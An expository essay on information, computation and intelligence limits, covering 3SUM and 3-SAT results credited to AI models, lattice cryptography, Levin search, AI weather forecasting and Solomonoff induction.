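For the best program, the first term is the epiplexity, the amount of structure that an observer with this time limit can learn from the data. The second is the time-bounded entropy, the amount of information that still looks random to that observer. Finzi and colleagues prove that, for fast programs, the output of a pseudorandom generator has almost the maximum time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity. The million bits therefore look almost entirely random to a fast program, which can learn almost nothing from them.

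One experiment by Finzi and colleagues shows both an information limit and a computation limit. It uses a cellular automaton, a row of cells that are each 0 or 1 and all change at once. Each cell's next value depends only on its own value and those of its two neighbours. The researchers put rows of 32 random cells through four steps of "rule 30", which produces random-looking patterns. They then trained a language model to predict the final row from the first, with some of the starting cells hidden.

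With h cells hidden, there are 2^h possible starting rows. After enough training, the model's average uncertainty about the final row settled at h bits, and more training could not reduce it because the model never saw the hidden cells. The computation needed to reach h bits grew exponentially with h, as one would expect if the model tried all 2^h candidates and discarded those that did not fit the part of the final row it had already seen.

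A second experiment is harder to interpret. The models were given the whole starting row of 64 cells and had to predict the row 48 steps later. They soon learned to predict rule 15, kept improving slowly on rule 54, and did not improve on rule 30. Applying rule 30 to 64 cells 48 times takes 3,072 look-ups in a table with eight entries, which is far less work than running a language model once. Finzi and colleagues nevertheless describe the rule's output as intractable to predict with limited computation. A short program would have predicted it perfectly, so the shortfall lies between V3 and V4 and counts toward the intelligence limit. Finzi and colleagues estimate their measures with neural networks because searching through all possible programs is infeasible, so the estimates reflect what those networks learned.

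Their further work on rule 54 supports this reading. One type of model had to give the final row directly, while another could write out the rows in between. On small compute budgets the first type did better. It appears to have learned the pattern's recurring shapes, such as "gliders" that travel along the row, and what happens when they collide. Beyond a certain budget the second type suddenly overtook it, probably because it had learned to apply the rule repeatedly. This better solution had a shorter description, so the estimated epiplexity fell. A model that could not carry out the simple step-by-step calculation had to learn more concepts to compensate.

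### Old problems and new ideas

An apparent computation limit can thus turn out to be an intelligence limit. In October 2026 this happened to two of the best-known limits in computer science. One concerned 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three of n given numbers add up to zero. Testing every triple takes about n^3 steps. The textbook method sorts the numbers and then, for each one, searches for two others that cancel it, starting from the two ends of the sorted list. If the sum of the three is too low, it moves up from the lower end, and if the sum is too high, down from the upper end. That takes about n steps for each number, or n^2 in all.

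For decades researchers found only slight improvements, and many adopted the hypothesis that no method could bring the exponent below 2. A similar hypothesis held that no method could bring the exponent below 3 for finding the shortest routes between all pairs of n places. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refutes both hypotheses, with exponents of 1.9992 and 2.9995. Anthropic's model Claude discovered the algorithm, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened it.

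The algorithm relies on Don Coppersmith's 1982 method for multiplying long, thin tables of numbers, which uses an algebraic identity that Arnold Schönhage published in 1981. Coppersmith's method splits the multiplication into a branching tree of smaller ones and computes every entry of the resulting table. 3SUM and shortest routes need only some of those entries, so the new algorithm follows only the branches that lead to them. Alman and Vassilevska Williams show that this leaves few enough branches to save time. The algebra had been in print for 44 years when they used it, and they had earlier tried similar approaches with other identities and failed.

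Other researchers had already shown how to turn 3SUM and shortest routes into this kind of multiplication. They had taken the connection as evidence that the multiplication was hard, since a fast method for it would also give fast methods for two famous problems. Because of the same connection, the new method sped up both problems and many others. Decades of failure on dozens of related problems were weaker evidence of hardness than they had seemed, because the problems shared an obstacle and so the failures were not independent.

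The practical gain is tiny. For a list of a billion numbers, ignoring constant factors, the ratio of the old running time to the new one is:

(10^9)^2 ÷ (10^9)^1.9992 = 10^0.0072 ≈ 1.017

So the idealised gain is about 1.7%, and for shortest routes among a billion places it is about 1%. The list would need 2^1250, or about 10^376, numbers for the new 3SUM exponent to make the search twice as fast. The discovery improved what people know about the best possible program, but Alman and Vassilevska Williams describe the constant factors as enormous, so the textbook method remains faster for any list a computer could hold.

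Researchers have also proved that 3SUM can be solved with only about n × (log n)^2 comparisons, each involving at most six of the numbers, if we don't count the computation needed to choose each comparison. For a billion numbers, that is around 10^12 comparisons, against 10^18 steps for the textbook method. Nearly all the work in the known methods is therefore processing data that the computer already has.

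The Exponential Time Hypothesis was refuted in the same month. It concerned 3-SAT, the problem of setting n switches on or off to satisfy every clause in a long list. Each clause names up to three switch positions and requires at least one of them. According to the hypothesis, the worst-case solving time grows exponentially with n. OpenAI and Anthropic each produced an algorithm whose worst-case time grows more slowly. As Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* points out, that time still grows faster than any fixed power of n, so whether P equals NP remains open.

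*Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) calculates how large a problem must be before Anthropic's algorithm beats the best earlier ones. For counting the solutions of problems with as many clauses as switches, the threshold was about 2^33,858 clauses. Majdoddin's improvements lowered it to about 2^420, or 10^126, still far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The paper also proves that, for general 3-SAT, no algorithm in a broad class that includes Anthropic's can offer any gain on problems with fewer than about 2^6000 switches. Some of the theory built on the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) survives. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that a weaker hypothesis from 1990 remains plausible and still supports somewhat weaker versions of the usual hardness results.

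### What the lattice results left standing

In November 2026, growth rates were again a poor guide to performance at real sizes, this time for codes that people use. Two US standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, are meant to withstand quantum computers. Their security rests on problems about lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* reports that an internal Claude model found a quantum algorithm that could outperform earlier methods on much larger versions of some of these problems. But the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 independent cryptographers, found that at the sizes in the standards, the algorithm would take far more computing power than the best earlier attacks, which are themselves impractical.

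IT-Administrator's *Anthropic rüttelt an Post-Quanten-Kryptografie* (2026) gives more of the panel's reasoning. Even 2^1000 quantum operations would not be nearly enough to break the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The attack gains its advantage as the blocks in a lattice grow larger, but these standards increase security by adding blocks and keep the size of each at 256. Anthropic found no new attack for ordinary computers and none on lattices without this block structure. According to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026), Anthropic's other three papers raised its confidence in unstructured lattices, while its long-term confidence in structured ones fell.

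The panel recommended continuing the move to the new standards but expected the attack to improve soon. On December 3 the US standards agency, NIST, reaffirmed its confidence in ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography* reports that US security agencies had acknowledged a day earlier that AI companies had made other discoveries affecting codes in use today. The agencies saw no immediate or widespread threat, but outsiders can't check that assessment because the companies have not published the discoveries.

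Nobody has proved that ML-KEM is secure, and none of these assessments claims otherwise. People are confident in it because good cryptographers have looked for a fast attack for years and found none. The 3SUM hypothesis had the same kind of support for longer.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Someone knows the key to a code, but nobody knows the answer to an open problem in mathematics, even though finding it requires no new observations. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859, states where a certain function equals zero, and these zeros determine how the prime numbers are distributed. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude. The proof was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean community certified it the next day. A second version, posted five days after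 the first, was 76,000 lines long.

The answer already followed from the axioms of mathematics in 1859, so a perfectly rational agent would have known it then. The obstacle must therefore have been computation, intelligence or both. Computers had checked more than ten trillion zeros, but checking them one by one could never have proved the hypothesis, because there are infinitely many. The proof does not show how much computation and intelligence each mattered, because Claude differed from earlier mathematicians in both. It did far more processing than a person could, and it used a different program.

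### Levin's universal search

In principle, computation alone could have found the proof. If a line of Lean averages 40 characters, the shorter version has about three million characters. With 100 possible symbols, there are about 10^6,000,000 texts of that length, and a computer that checked them one by one would eventually reach a valid proof. In 1973 the mathematician Leonid Levin published a much better way to replace insight with computation. His method works for any problem whose solutions are quick to check.

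Levin's universal search looks through programs instead of solutions. It runs all possible programs side by side and gives a program of L bits about 2^-L of the processing time. Whenever a program prints a possible solution, the search checks it and stops if it is correct. If some program of L bits solves the problem in t steps, universal search needs about 2^L × t steps, plus the time for checking. Apart from the factor 2^L, which doesn't grow with the size of the problem, universal search is as fast as the best program for the problem, even if nobody has discovered that program.

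The drawback is the constant. The table assumes that the computer runs 10^18 steps a second and that the best program, if someone knew it, would need only a million steps.

| Length of the best program | Constant factor | Time for universal search |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 10^12 | 1 second |
| 80 bits | 10^24 | 38,000 years |
| 128 bits | 3 × 10^38 | 10^19 years |
| 1,000 bytes | 10^2408 | 10^2389 years |

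When a list contains three numbers that add up to zero, universal search finds them in a time that grows at essentially the same rate as the 2026 algorithm's. For such lists, computer scientists therefore had a method that matched the new exponent in 1973, though they didn't know it. The method was useless in practice because its constant factor was too large without the idea that reduces it.

In universal search, each bit of the right program that someone already knows also halves the search, so knowing 40 bits shortens it as much as using a computer a trillion times faster. Computation and intelligence can therefore substitute for each other in principle, but each missing bit doubles the computation needed, which soon makes the substitution impossible in practice. Neither can replace a missing observation. Universal search cannot break a one-time pad, for example, because a codebreaker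 has no way to check whether the message was NORTH or SOUTH.

### Does complexity theory limit superintelligence?

Complexity theory studies how the computation a problem requires grows with its size. Some writers have used it to argue that superintelligence would change little, an argument that Gwern Branwen's essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* sets out and tries to refute. These writers say that if most important problems grow steeply harder with size, even the best agent can solve only slightly larger ones than its rivals, for slightly larger rewards.

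In one version, the writer Ramez Naam supposes that the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence. A machine twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design a mind only about 1.4 times as intelligent as the team, or 70% as intelligent as the machine. Branwen replies that the machine could do better by copying itself. He also points out that Naam holds computation fixed, whereas an intelligent machine could acquire more.

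The benefit of more computation depends on the problem. If the work grows as n^2, where n is the problem's size, a million times as much computation can solve problems a thousand times as large. If it grows as 2^n, as in a search for a key of n bits, the same increase adds only about 20 bits to the length of key that can be found. Naam's conclusion is therefore reasonable for problems of the second kind, if no better method exists and only an exact solution will do. Branwen's main objection is that these conditions rarely hold.

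Branwen notes that some of the supposed limits are only conjectures. The events of October 2026 proved him right, but they also suggest that this may have little practical effect, since the gain for 3SUM was 1.7% and the threshold for 3-SAT was 2^420 clauses. Branwen himself ranked this reason as the least important in practice, though the attack on HAWK shows that there are exceptions. Similarly, Knodel (2026) argues in *How to Respond Not if but When* that even if P = NP, the effect on cryptography would depend on how efficiently anyone could solve the problems.

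Branwen gives more weight to the difference between the worst case and the typical one. Ryan Williams, a complexity theorist at MIT quoted in Mediafax's *OpenAI anunță o descoperire surprinzătoare*, says that people solve 3-SAT and related problems all the time, for example to verify that computer chips and programs work correctly, although no known method is much faster than 2^n in the worst case for the general problem. Branwen mentions a planning program that solved a problem with 1.46 million variables and 141 million clauses. Trying every combination would have been hopeless, but practical problems often have structure that a program can exploit. Codes are different because their designers choose them so that a typical key is as hard to find as any other.

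Many tasks also don't need a perfect solution. In the travelling salesman problem, the goal is to find the shortest tour through a set of cities. The largest case that Branwen lists as solved exactly has 85,900 cities, but by 2007 researchers had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities that was at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible one. A shipping company would hardly notice the difference. A nearly correct key to a code, however, is useless, because one wrong bit in a 128-bit key turns the message into gibberish, with no sign that the other 127 bits are correct.

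Branwen argues that small gains can have large consequences in brains as well as in chess. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, 113 times as many as a cat's. Each added neuron may have helped less than the one before, yet humans, unlike cats, have transformed the planet. This comparison is weaker than his other evidence because it does not show what the neurons would have achieved without hands, language and knowledge handed down over thousands of generations.

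His remaining reason is that an agent can often change the problem. For example, someone who can read a 128-bit key from a bugged computer doesn't have to search for it. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 showed how the US National Security Agency gets around encryption it can't break. Branwen's list of its methods includes intercepting computers in the mail to plant hardware in them, obtaining keys by legal order and putting secret weaknesses into software.

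## Weather forecasting: unknown conditions and imperfect models

Weather forecasters never know the full state of the atmosphere, because satellites, aircraft and weather stations measure it only at certain places and times. Forecasters combine these measurements into an estimate of the whole atmosphere's state, called an analysis, and a model calculates how that state will change. A forecast can therefore be wrong because the analysis was inaccurate (state error) or because the model is imperfect (model error).

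State error comes from missing information about the atmosphere, but model error is harder to classify. A model may be crude because its grid is too coarse to show individual clouds, which a bigger computer could fix, or because nobody has found a better way to represent clouds on a coarse grid.

### Why better measurements buy so little

The atmosphere is chaotic, which means that small errors grow like a debt at compound interest. Valadão, Aurell and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence*, give the usual formula for how far ahead a forecast can reach:

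forecast horizon ≈ (1/λ) × ln(tolerated error ÷ initial error)

Here λ, the Lyapunov exponent, is the rate at which errors grow, and ln is the natural logarithm. If errors double every day, λ is about 0.69 per day, and a forecast whose initial error is 1% of the tolerated error has a horizon of 6.6 days. Measuring ten times as accurately extends the horizon to 10 days, and a hundred times as accurately to 13.3 days. Each tenfold improvement adds 3.3 days, so the accuracy required grows exponentially with the horizon.

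Heninger's pinball example, published by the research organisation AI Impacts, shows where such growth comes from. A ball bounces between three round discs on a flat, frictionless board. Each disc has a radius R of 2 cm, and the gaps between them are at least L = 5 cm. Imagine two balls approaching a disc on parallel paths a tiny distance d apart. Because the disc is curved, they hit it at slightly different angles. The angles differ by at least d/R, and the bounce doubles the difference. By the time the balls have crossed the gap to the next disc, the distance between them is at least:

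L × 2d/R = 5 × 2d/2 = 5d

Every bounce therefore multiplies the error by at least five. An error the size of an atom, 10^-10 metres, grows to 5^12 × 10^-10 metres, or 2.4 cm, after 12 bounces. That is more than the radius of a disc, so one ball could hit a disc in the middle while the other missed it. A camera accurate to a thousandth of a millimetre allows predictions of about six bounces. Improving its accuracy ten thousandfold, to the width of an atom, adds fewer than six more. Heisenberg's uncertainty principle limits further improvement, because measuring the ball's position more precisely makes its velocity less certain.

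Computation is hardly a limit here. The ball's path follows from simple geometry, and each bounce loses about 0.7 of a decimal digit of accuracy, so predicting 12 bounces takes eight or nine digits. A pocket calculator can handle that many digits, but no instrument can measure that precisely. An omniscient agent would know where the ball goes next, so the gap between V1 and V2 is an information limit that nobody can remove.

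Some people are nevertheless much better at pinball than others. AI Impacts explains that professionals catch the ball with the flippers and shoot it up ramps that score points and return it safely. They do well by keeping the ball away from the parts of the board where they can't predict its path. A limit on how well players can predict the ball therefore doesn't limit their scores to the same degree.

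### Lorenz's stronger claim

In the pinball formula, improving the measurements can extend the forecast horizon without limit. In 1969, the meteorologist Edward Lorenz suggested that this may not be true of the atmosphere. He proposed that certain fluids follow exact laws but are "observationally indistinguishable from indeterministic systems". Within a fixed time, two states of such a fluid that differ by a small error become as different as two states picked at random, and making the error smaller does not lengthen that time. Popular accounts use "butterfly effect" for any chaotic growth of errors, but some physicists call Lorenz's stronger claim the real butterfly effect.

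The claim depends on the atmosphere having swirls of many sizes, with small ones changing much faster than large ones. Valadão and colleagues retrace a classic argument. An error in swirls of one size spreads to swirls twice as large in roughly the time that the smaller ones take to turn over. In the standard theory of turbulence, halving a swirl's size shortens this time by 37%. A swirl 4,000 km across with winds of 10 metres per second takes about 4.6 days to turn over. An error that starts in the tiniest swirls therefore ruins the forecast of the largest after:

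4.6 + 2.9 + 1.8 + 1.2 + 0.7 + … ≈ 12.5 days

The sum has infinitely many terms but a finite total. If forecasters could measure every swirl down to 4 km across, they could forecast up to 12.4 days ahead. Measuring down to 4 metres would take about a million times as many instruments but would add less than two hours.

*Power law error growth in multi-hierarchical chaotic systems* (2019) states that, in general, the forecast horizon is finite if the error's growth rate rises fast enough as the error shrinks. In turbulence, halving an error in wind speed makes it double four times as fast. Halving the initial error repeatedly therefore extends the forecast horizon by 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + … of the original doubling time, or one third in total. In ordinary chaos, each halving adds a full doubling time.

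Below about a millimetre, viscosity smooths the air and ordinary chaos returns, so in principle better measurements could extend the forecast again. But errors grow extremely fast at that scale. By Valadão and colleagues' formula, predicting a swirl 1 km across for an extra 100 seconds would require an initial error about 10^13,700 times smaller. The random motion of molecules makes this impossible. Valadão and colleagues calculate that this thermal noise alone can spread to the largest swirls in roughly the time those swirls take to turn over, which would be enough to make the forecast fail.

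The argument is not a proof. *Quantum Reality, Complex Numbers and the Meteorological Butterfly Effect* notes that settling whether the full equations of fluid motion have a finite horizon would be worth a million-dollar Millennium Prize. The 12.5-day total is only an illustration, because real weather does not follow this simple theory at every scale. Lorenz's 1969 model left out friction and the temperature contrasts that drive storms, and he later acknowledged the problem.

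*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026) reviews simulations that include these processes. In one, skilful forecasts outside the tropics reached about 15 days when initial errors were cut to a tenth of their current size. In others, the limit was 17 days outside the tropics and more than 20 days within them. The best current models are skilful for nine or ten days, so these estimates suggest that forecasts outside the tropics could be extended by about a week.

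### Thirty-day forecasts in hindsight

Vonich and Hakim then challenged these estimates with an experiment. They used GraphCast, an AI forecasting model that Google DeepMind trained on decades of past weather. They treated ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), as the truth.

The researchers chose 732 starting times, two for each day of 2020. For each one, they ran GraphCast from the ERA5 state, compared the forecast with the actual weather, and calculated how each number in the starting state had contributed to the error. They then adjusted all the numbers slightly to reduce the error and repeated the process many times, beginning with two-day forecasts and working up to 14 days.

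After ten days, forecasts from the adjusted states had 86% less error on average than forecasts from the original ones, and every forecast's error fell by at least 77%. For 61 of the starting times, Vonich and Hakim extended the search to 32 days. The resulting forecasts of large-scale pressure patterns stayed above the usual threshold for practical skill for 27.5 days and showed some detectable skill for 33 days.

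Nobody could have issued these forecasts at the time, because finding the best starting state for a 14-day forecast from January 1 requires knowing the weather for the next 14 days. When Vonich and Hakim added the average of all 732 adjustments to each starting state, the error fell by only 1–2%. Nearly all the improvement came from adjustments specific to one date, which the search had calculated from later weather.

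We could still learn something about the atmosphere from the experiment if the adjusted states were closer to the truth, and there is some evidence that they were. The adjustments were about as large as the usual errors in an analysis, and on average they strengthened a tropical circulation that, according to balloon measurements, is too weak in ERA5. But a more accurate starting state should help any good model, so Vonich and Hakim also gave the adjusted states to Pangu-Weather, an AI model with a different design. On the fourth day, when Pangu-Weather improved most, the adjusted states reduced its error by only 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast.

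Part of this difference arises because GraphCast starts from two snapshots of the atmosphere taken six hours apart, whereas Pangu-Weather uses only one, so half of the adjusted data went unused. The rest suggests that many adjustments introduced errors into the starting state that cancelled out GraphCast's own errors. In a chaotic model, small changes at the start have large effects later, so a search that knows how the weather turned out can find many such cancellations.

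### A wrong start or a wrong model?

Similarly, suppose you set a clock by a radio signal at 6 a.m., and by noon it is ten minutes slow. The signal may have been ten minutes late, or the clock may lose time. Setting the clock ten minutes ahead of the signal would have given the right time at noon in either case, so you can't tell which fault you had from the fact that this correction works.

In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (November 2026), Vonich and Hakim left the starting state alone and added small corrections to GraphCast's internal weights instead. For 36 dates in 2017, this reduced the error over ten days by 76%, compared with 79% for adjusting the starting state and 80% for adjusting both. They also tried 11 mixtures of the two corrections, from almost all model to almost all starting state. Every mixture reduced a slightly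 different measure of error by between 74% and 80%.

Correcting either the state or the model while holding the other fixed greatly improves the forecast, so by this simple test both limit it. When Vonich and Hakim fitted the two corrections separately, the corrections were substitutes. Their gains of 79% and 76% cannot add up, since the total would exceed 100%. But when the researchers fitted both corrections together and then applied each one alone, the corrections were complements. In one mixture, the separate gains totaled 41%, while the two corrections together achieved 79%. Whether the corrections are substitutes or complements therefore depends on how the researchers found them.

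The simple test also has a flaw. Information limits an outcome if more accurate information would improve it. Vonich and Hakim's search changed the starting state in whatever way reduced the forecast error, whether or not the new state was more accurate. A better forecast after such a change does not show that errors in the original state limited the forecast.

A second clock of a different make would help find the fault. If it was set by the same signal and is also ten minutes slow, the signal was probably late. Vonich and Hakim used a second model, Pangu-Weather, in the same way. At each step of the search, they accepted a change to the starting state only if it improved both models' forecasts. If the change helped GraphCast alone, they rejected it and corrected GraphCast's weights instead. The table shows how much the resulting starting states reduced each model's error without any correction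 to the weights.

| Search method | GraphCast | Pangu-Weather |
|---|---|---|
| Without the referee | 79% | 14% |
| With the referee | 31% | 21% |

The gap between the models narrowed from 64 percentage points (before rounding) to 10. GraphCast lost little overall, because the new starting states and weight corrections together still reduced its error by 75%. Much of what had looked like a correction to the state was therefore specific to GraphCast.

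The improvement cannot be neatly divided into 31 points from the state and 44 from the model, because the corrections to the weights worked only with the starting states for which the search had fitted them. Applied to the original ERA5 state, they improved the first day's forecast by 7% but made the fifth day's 9% worse. Both models were also trained on ERA5, so they may share errors that the referee cannot detect. On half of the dates, stopping the original search early gave Pangu-Weather a better forecast than using the referee did.

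Vonich and Hakim also fitted a separate correction to the model for each day of the forecast. The error over ten days fell by 87%, but corrections this flexible may have fitted chance features of those ten days. This possibility made them less confident that their 30-day forecasts had revealed a longer limit on predicting the atmosphere, and they could not tell how much of the improvement came from overfitting.

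### The missing butterfly effect

Another reason to be careful with the 30-day result is that the usual AI models don't show the real butterfly effect. When researchers run detailed physics-based models from nearly identical starting states, smaller differences grow faster than larger ones, as Lorenz expected, but in the usual AI models small differences grow at the same slow rate whatever their size. In *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?*, Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran nine AI models for a simulated year and found that the stable ones removed small-scale noise that the researchers had added to the inputs.

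Models that forecast a range of outcomes don't clearly do better. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026) tested four of them in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* and concluded that they struggle to reproduce the rapid early growth of small errors. But their evidence comes from a single starting date, and only one model, NeuralGCM, clearly failed. The other three began with small-scale differences that were already near their maximum.

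Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, trace the missing butterfly effect to training data that leave out small, fast motions. To test this, they trained networks of the same design on different amounts of detail from a simple artificial atmosphere devised by Lorenz, in which eight slow variables stand for large-scale weather and 256 fast ones for small-scale motions. Networks trained only on the slow variables at long intervals forecast them well but showed no butterfly effect. When the training data included all the variables at short intervals, the networks reproduced something like the butterfly effect, but their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse.

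Small motions affect large ones in two ways. Their average effect is fairly regular, and a network can learn it from the large-scale data alone. Errors in their details also spread to the larger motions, but a network that isn't given those details avoids these errors. In the artificial atmosphere, errors in the slow variables grew about eight times more slowly in the network trained on the coarsest data than in the true system.

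Pangu-Weather shows the same trade-off. Its developers trained four versions, which advance the forecast by 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours at a time. Hassanzadeh and colleagues found that as the step shrank from 24 hours to one, small differences began to grow rapidly, as they do in physics-based models, but the period of useful skill fell from 9.3 days to 2.0. This evidence is weaker than that from the artificial atmosphere, where the researchers could add the fast variables without changing the number of steps. The one-hour version of Pangu-Weather needs 24 steps to forecast a day, so errors have more chances to accumulate, and it also produced small-scale variation that is barely present in ERA5.

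More information therefore made the forecasts worse. A perfectly rational forecaster could ignore the extra detail, so more data cannot lower V2. But a real network may use the detail badly, and leaving it out can bring V4 closer to V2.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues also trained networks to predict earlier weather from later weather. A physics-based model fails at this almost at once, because friction in reverse speeds up motion instead of slowing it, and tiny errors grow rapidly. Their network for real weather could predict 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future. It had evidently learned a smoother and more reversible atmosphere than the real one.

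Small errors probably spread very little in GraphCast too, which weakens the argument from the 30-day forecasts. Vonich and Hakim reasoned that if some starting state leads to a good 30-day forecast of the real weather, small-scale errors may have little effect on large-scale weather. But such a starting state is easier to find in a model where small errors barely spread, whether or not the atmosphere behaves the same way.

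### Less computation, the same observations

AI models forecast the weather better than expected. An early idea for forecasting from data alone was to find a past day that closely resembled today and see what happened next. Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite an estimate that this would require about 10^30 years of records. Modern networks work with about 40 years because they learn how the weather changes in general instead of looking for a match. A poor method therefore accounted for much of what had looked like a shortage of information.

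The new method also needs little computing power. A forecast from ECMWF's AI system takes less than a minute on a single graphics processor, according to the centre's *Machine Learning Process for AIFS ENS*. The centre began issuing sets of 51 AI forecasts in July 2025. ECMWF (2025) reported that they ran over ten times faster than the physics-based system and used about a thousandth of the energy. They were also up to 20% more accurate on many measures. NOAA (2025), the US weather agency, says that a 16-day forecast from its AI model needs about 0.3% of the computing resources of its main physics-based model.

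Some of the energy saving comes from using a coarser grid. ECMWF's AI forecasts use a 31 km grid, while its physics-based ones use a 9 km grid. Halving the grid spacing in a physics-based model requires roughly eight times as much computation, so a physics-based model with a 31 km grid would need about 40 times less. On equal grids, the AI forecasts would therefore use perhaps 25 times less energy, though the coarser physics-based model would also be less accurate than the 9 km one.

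The figures also leave out the computation used in training, according to CBS News' *NOAA says its new AI-driven weather models improve forecast speed and accuracy*. Daryl Kleist of NOAA told CBS News that much of the AI models' skill comes from training on past analyses, many of them produced by older physics-based models. An AI forecast thus relies on decades of earlier computation, much as a chess player with a tablebase does.

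ECMWF's 51 AI forecasts still depend on a physics-based system to estimate the current state of the atmosphere. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes an AI system that skips this estimate and forecasts directly from observations. The centre is now testing it in real time. The system still needs satellites and weather stations to supply the observations.

NOAA's AI models save a great deal of computation, but the agency expects them to extend useful forecasts by no more than 18 to 24 hours. If computation were the main limit on how far ahead forecasts are useful, such a large saving should have extended them further, because forecasters could use the saved computation to run more detailed models. Hassanzadeh and colleagues point out that even in physics-based models, finer grids bring diminishing returns for large-scale weather, partly because the small motions they newly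 resolve introduce their own fast-growing errors.

Forecasters can still say something useful about later weeks by predicting whether a week is likely to be colder or wetter than usual, rather than whether it will snow on a particular day. That may be enough for a power company deciding whether to bring in extra repair crews. ECMWF's *AIFS-SUBS* (2026) reports that the centre's experimental AI forecasts now reach six weeks ahead. In CBS News' *MIT researchers use AI to improve weather forecasts up to 6 weeks*, the climate scientist Judah Cohen describes a system that makes such forecasts two to six weeks ahead by correcting the regular errors of existing models. In a forecasting competition, it improved on historical averages by twice as much as a leading model did, though Cohen calls its accuracy modest.

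## Inferring the laws of physics from a short video

Weather forecasters know most of the laws that govern the atmosphere, but an agent that did not know the laws would have to work them out from what it saw. Eliezer Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008) explores how little it might need to see. Distant stars flicker in a code that carries pictures, and an unusually clever humanity spends ten years on each one. The first picture contains 4,194,304 bits, about half a megabyte. After the fourth, physicists can predict the next ones almost exactly.

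Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, concludes that even Einstein used his data very inefficiently. If a superintelligence watched a falling apple through a webcam, he writes, it would think of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame. It might rank the theory below Newton's, but the theory would be "still a hypothesis under direct consideration". He does not claim that the superintelligence could confirm it. The third frame matters because it takes two frames to show a speed and three to show an acceleration.

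### Weighing every possible law

Yudkowsky measures efficiency against Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of learning that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. It treats every computer program that prints a stream of observations as a hypothesis about the world. A program of L bits starts with a weight of 2^-L, the same share it gets in Levin's universal search, so simpler hypotheses start with more weight. When an observation arrives, Bayes' rule multiplies each program's weight by the probability the program gave to that observation, so a program that ruled it out drops to zero. The forecast for the next observation is the weighted average of the remaining programs' predictions.

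Suppose that law A takes 20 bits to write and law B takes 30. Before any data arrive, A is 2^10, or 1,024, times as probable as B. If A treats a yes-or-no observation as a coin toss and B predicts it correctly, B's odds relative to A double. After ten such observations the two laws are equally probable, and after 20, B is 1,024 times as probable as A. Observations that both laws predict equally well do not change the odds, even if there are a million of them.

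This arithmetic makes Yudkowsky's claim look modest. If general relativity took 100 bits more to write than Newton's theory, Newton's would start out about 10^30 times as probable, but 100 bits of the right evidence would make the two equally probable, and a webcam frame can contain millions of bits. Yudkowsky accepts that one bit of data can, on average, eliminate at most half of the remaining probability, and that a repetitive message contains no more information than its compressed version, but he argues that these limits lie far above anything people achieve. Whether a frame provides enough evidence depends on how many of its bits help distinguish the two theories.

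Solomonoff induction also gives every computable theory some weight before it has any data, so in the weakest sense general relativity is under consideration before the first frame shows the apple. Yudkowsky's claim is interesting only if the theory would rank high enough for a real reasoner to notice it, and he does not say how high that is.

### A limit on mistakes

Solomonoff induction learns quickly when the world is simple. Suppose that the shortest program that prints everything the agent will ever see is L bits long, and let p1, p2 and so on be the probabilities that the method gave to each bit just before it appeared. Then:

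log2(1/p1) + log2(1/p2) + log2(1/p3) + … ≤ L

The true program starts with a weight of 2^-L and keeps it, so the product of the probabilities the method gives to the bits that actually occur cannot fall below 2^-L. Whenever the method favours the wrong bit, it has given the right one a probability of at most one half, which at least halves the product. The method can therefore make at most L such mistakes, however long the stream goes on. If the world's program fits in a kilobyte, the limit is about 8,000 mistakes. If the world involves chance, the same limit applies to the average extra loss compared with a forecaster who knew the true probabilities from the start. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as the most data-efficient one possible, averaged over all computable worlds.

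The limit applies to the number of mistakes, not to when they happen, because two theories may agree for a million frames and differ on the next. It also covers only predictions, not explanations. If two theories agree about every apple, a forecaster can use the wrong one forever without making a mistake. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt, Regev and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar gap in AI's recent contributions to physics. Early systems looked for equations, while more recent ones, such as the weather model GraphCast, predict accurately but offer no clear theoretical understanding.

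### AIXI and the choice of language

Marcus Hutter's AIXI turns Solomonoff induction into an agent. At each step, it takes the action with the highest expected total reward, averaged over all computable worlds using Solomonoff's weights. It has unlimited computation but only the observations it receives, so its score is a case of V2, perfect rationality. AIXI runs an experiment whenever doing so would raise its expected total reward, but a superintelligence that can only watch a webcam can't run experiments.

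Shane Legg and Hutter used the same average to define a measure of intelligence:

score of policy f = Σ 2^-K(E) × V(f, E)

K(E) is the length of the shortest program for world E, and V(f, E) is the reward that the policy earns there. AIXI has the highest possible score by definition. The score depends only on behaviour, so it cannot distinguish an agent that did badly because of a slow computer from one that did badly because of a poor program. Bounded optimality does make this distinction.

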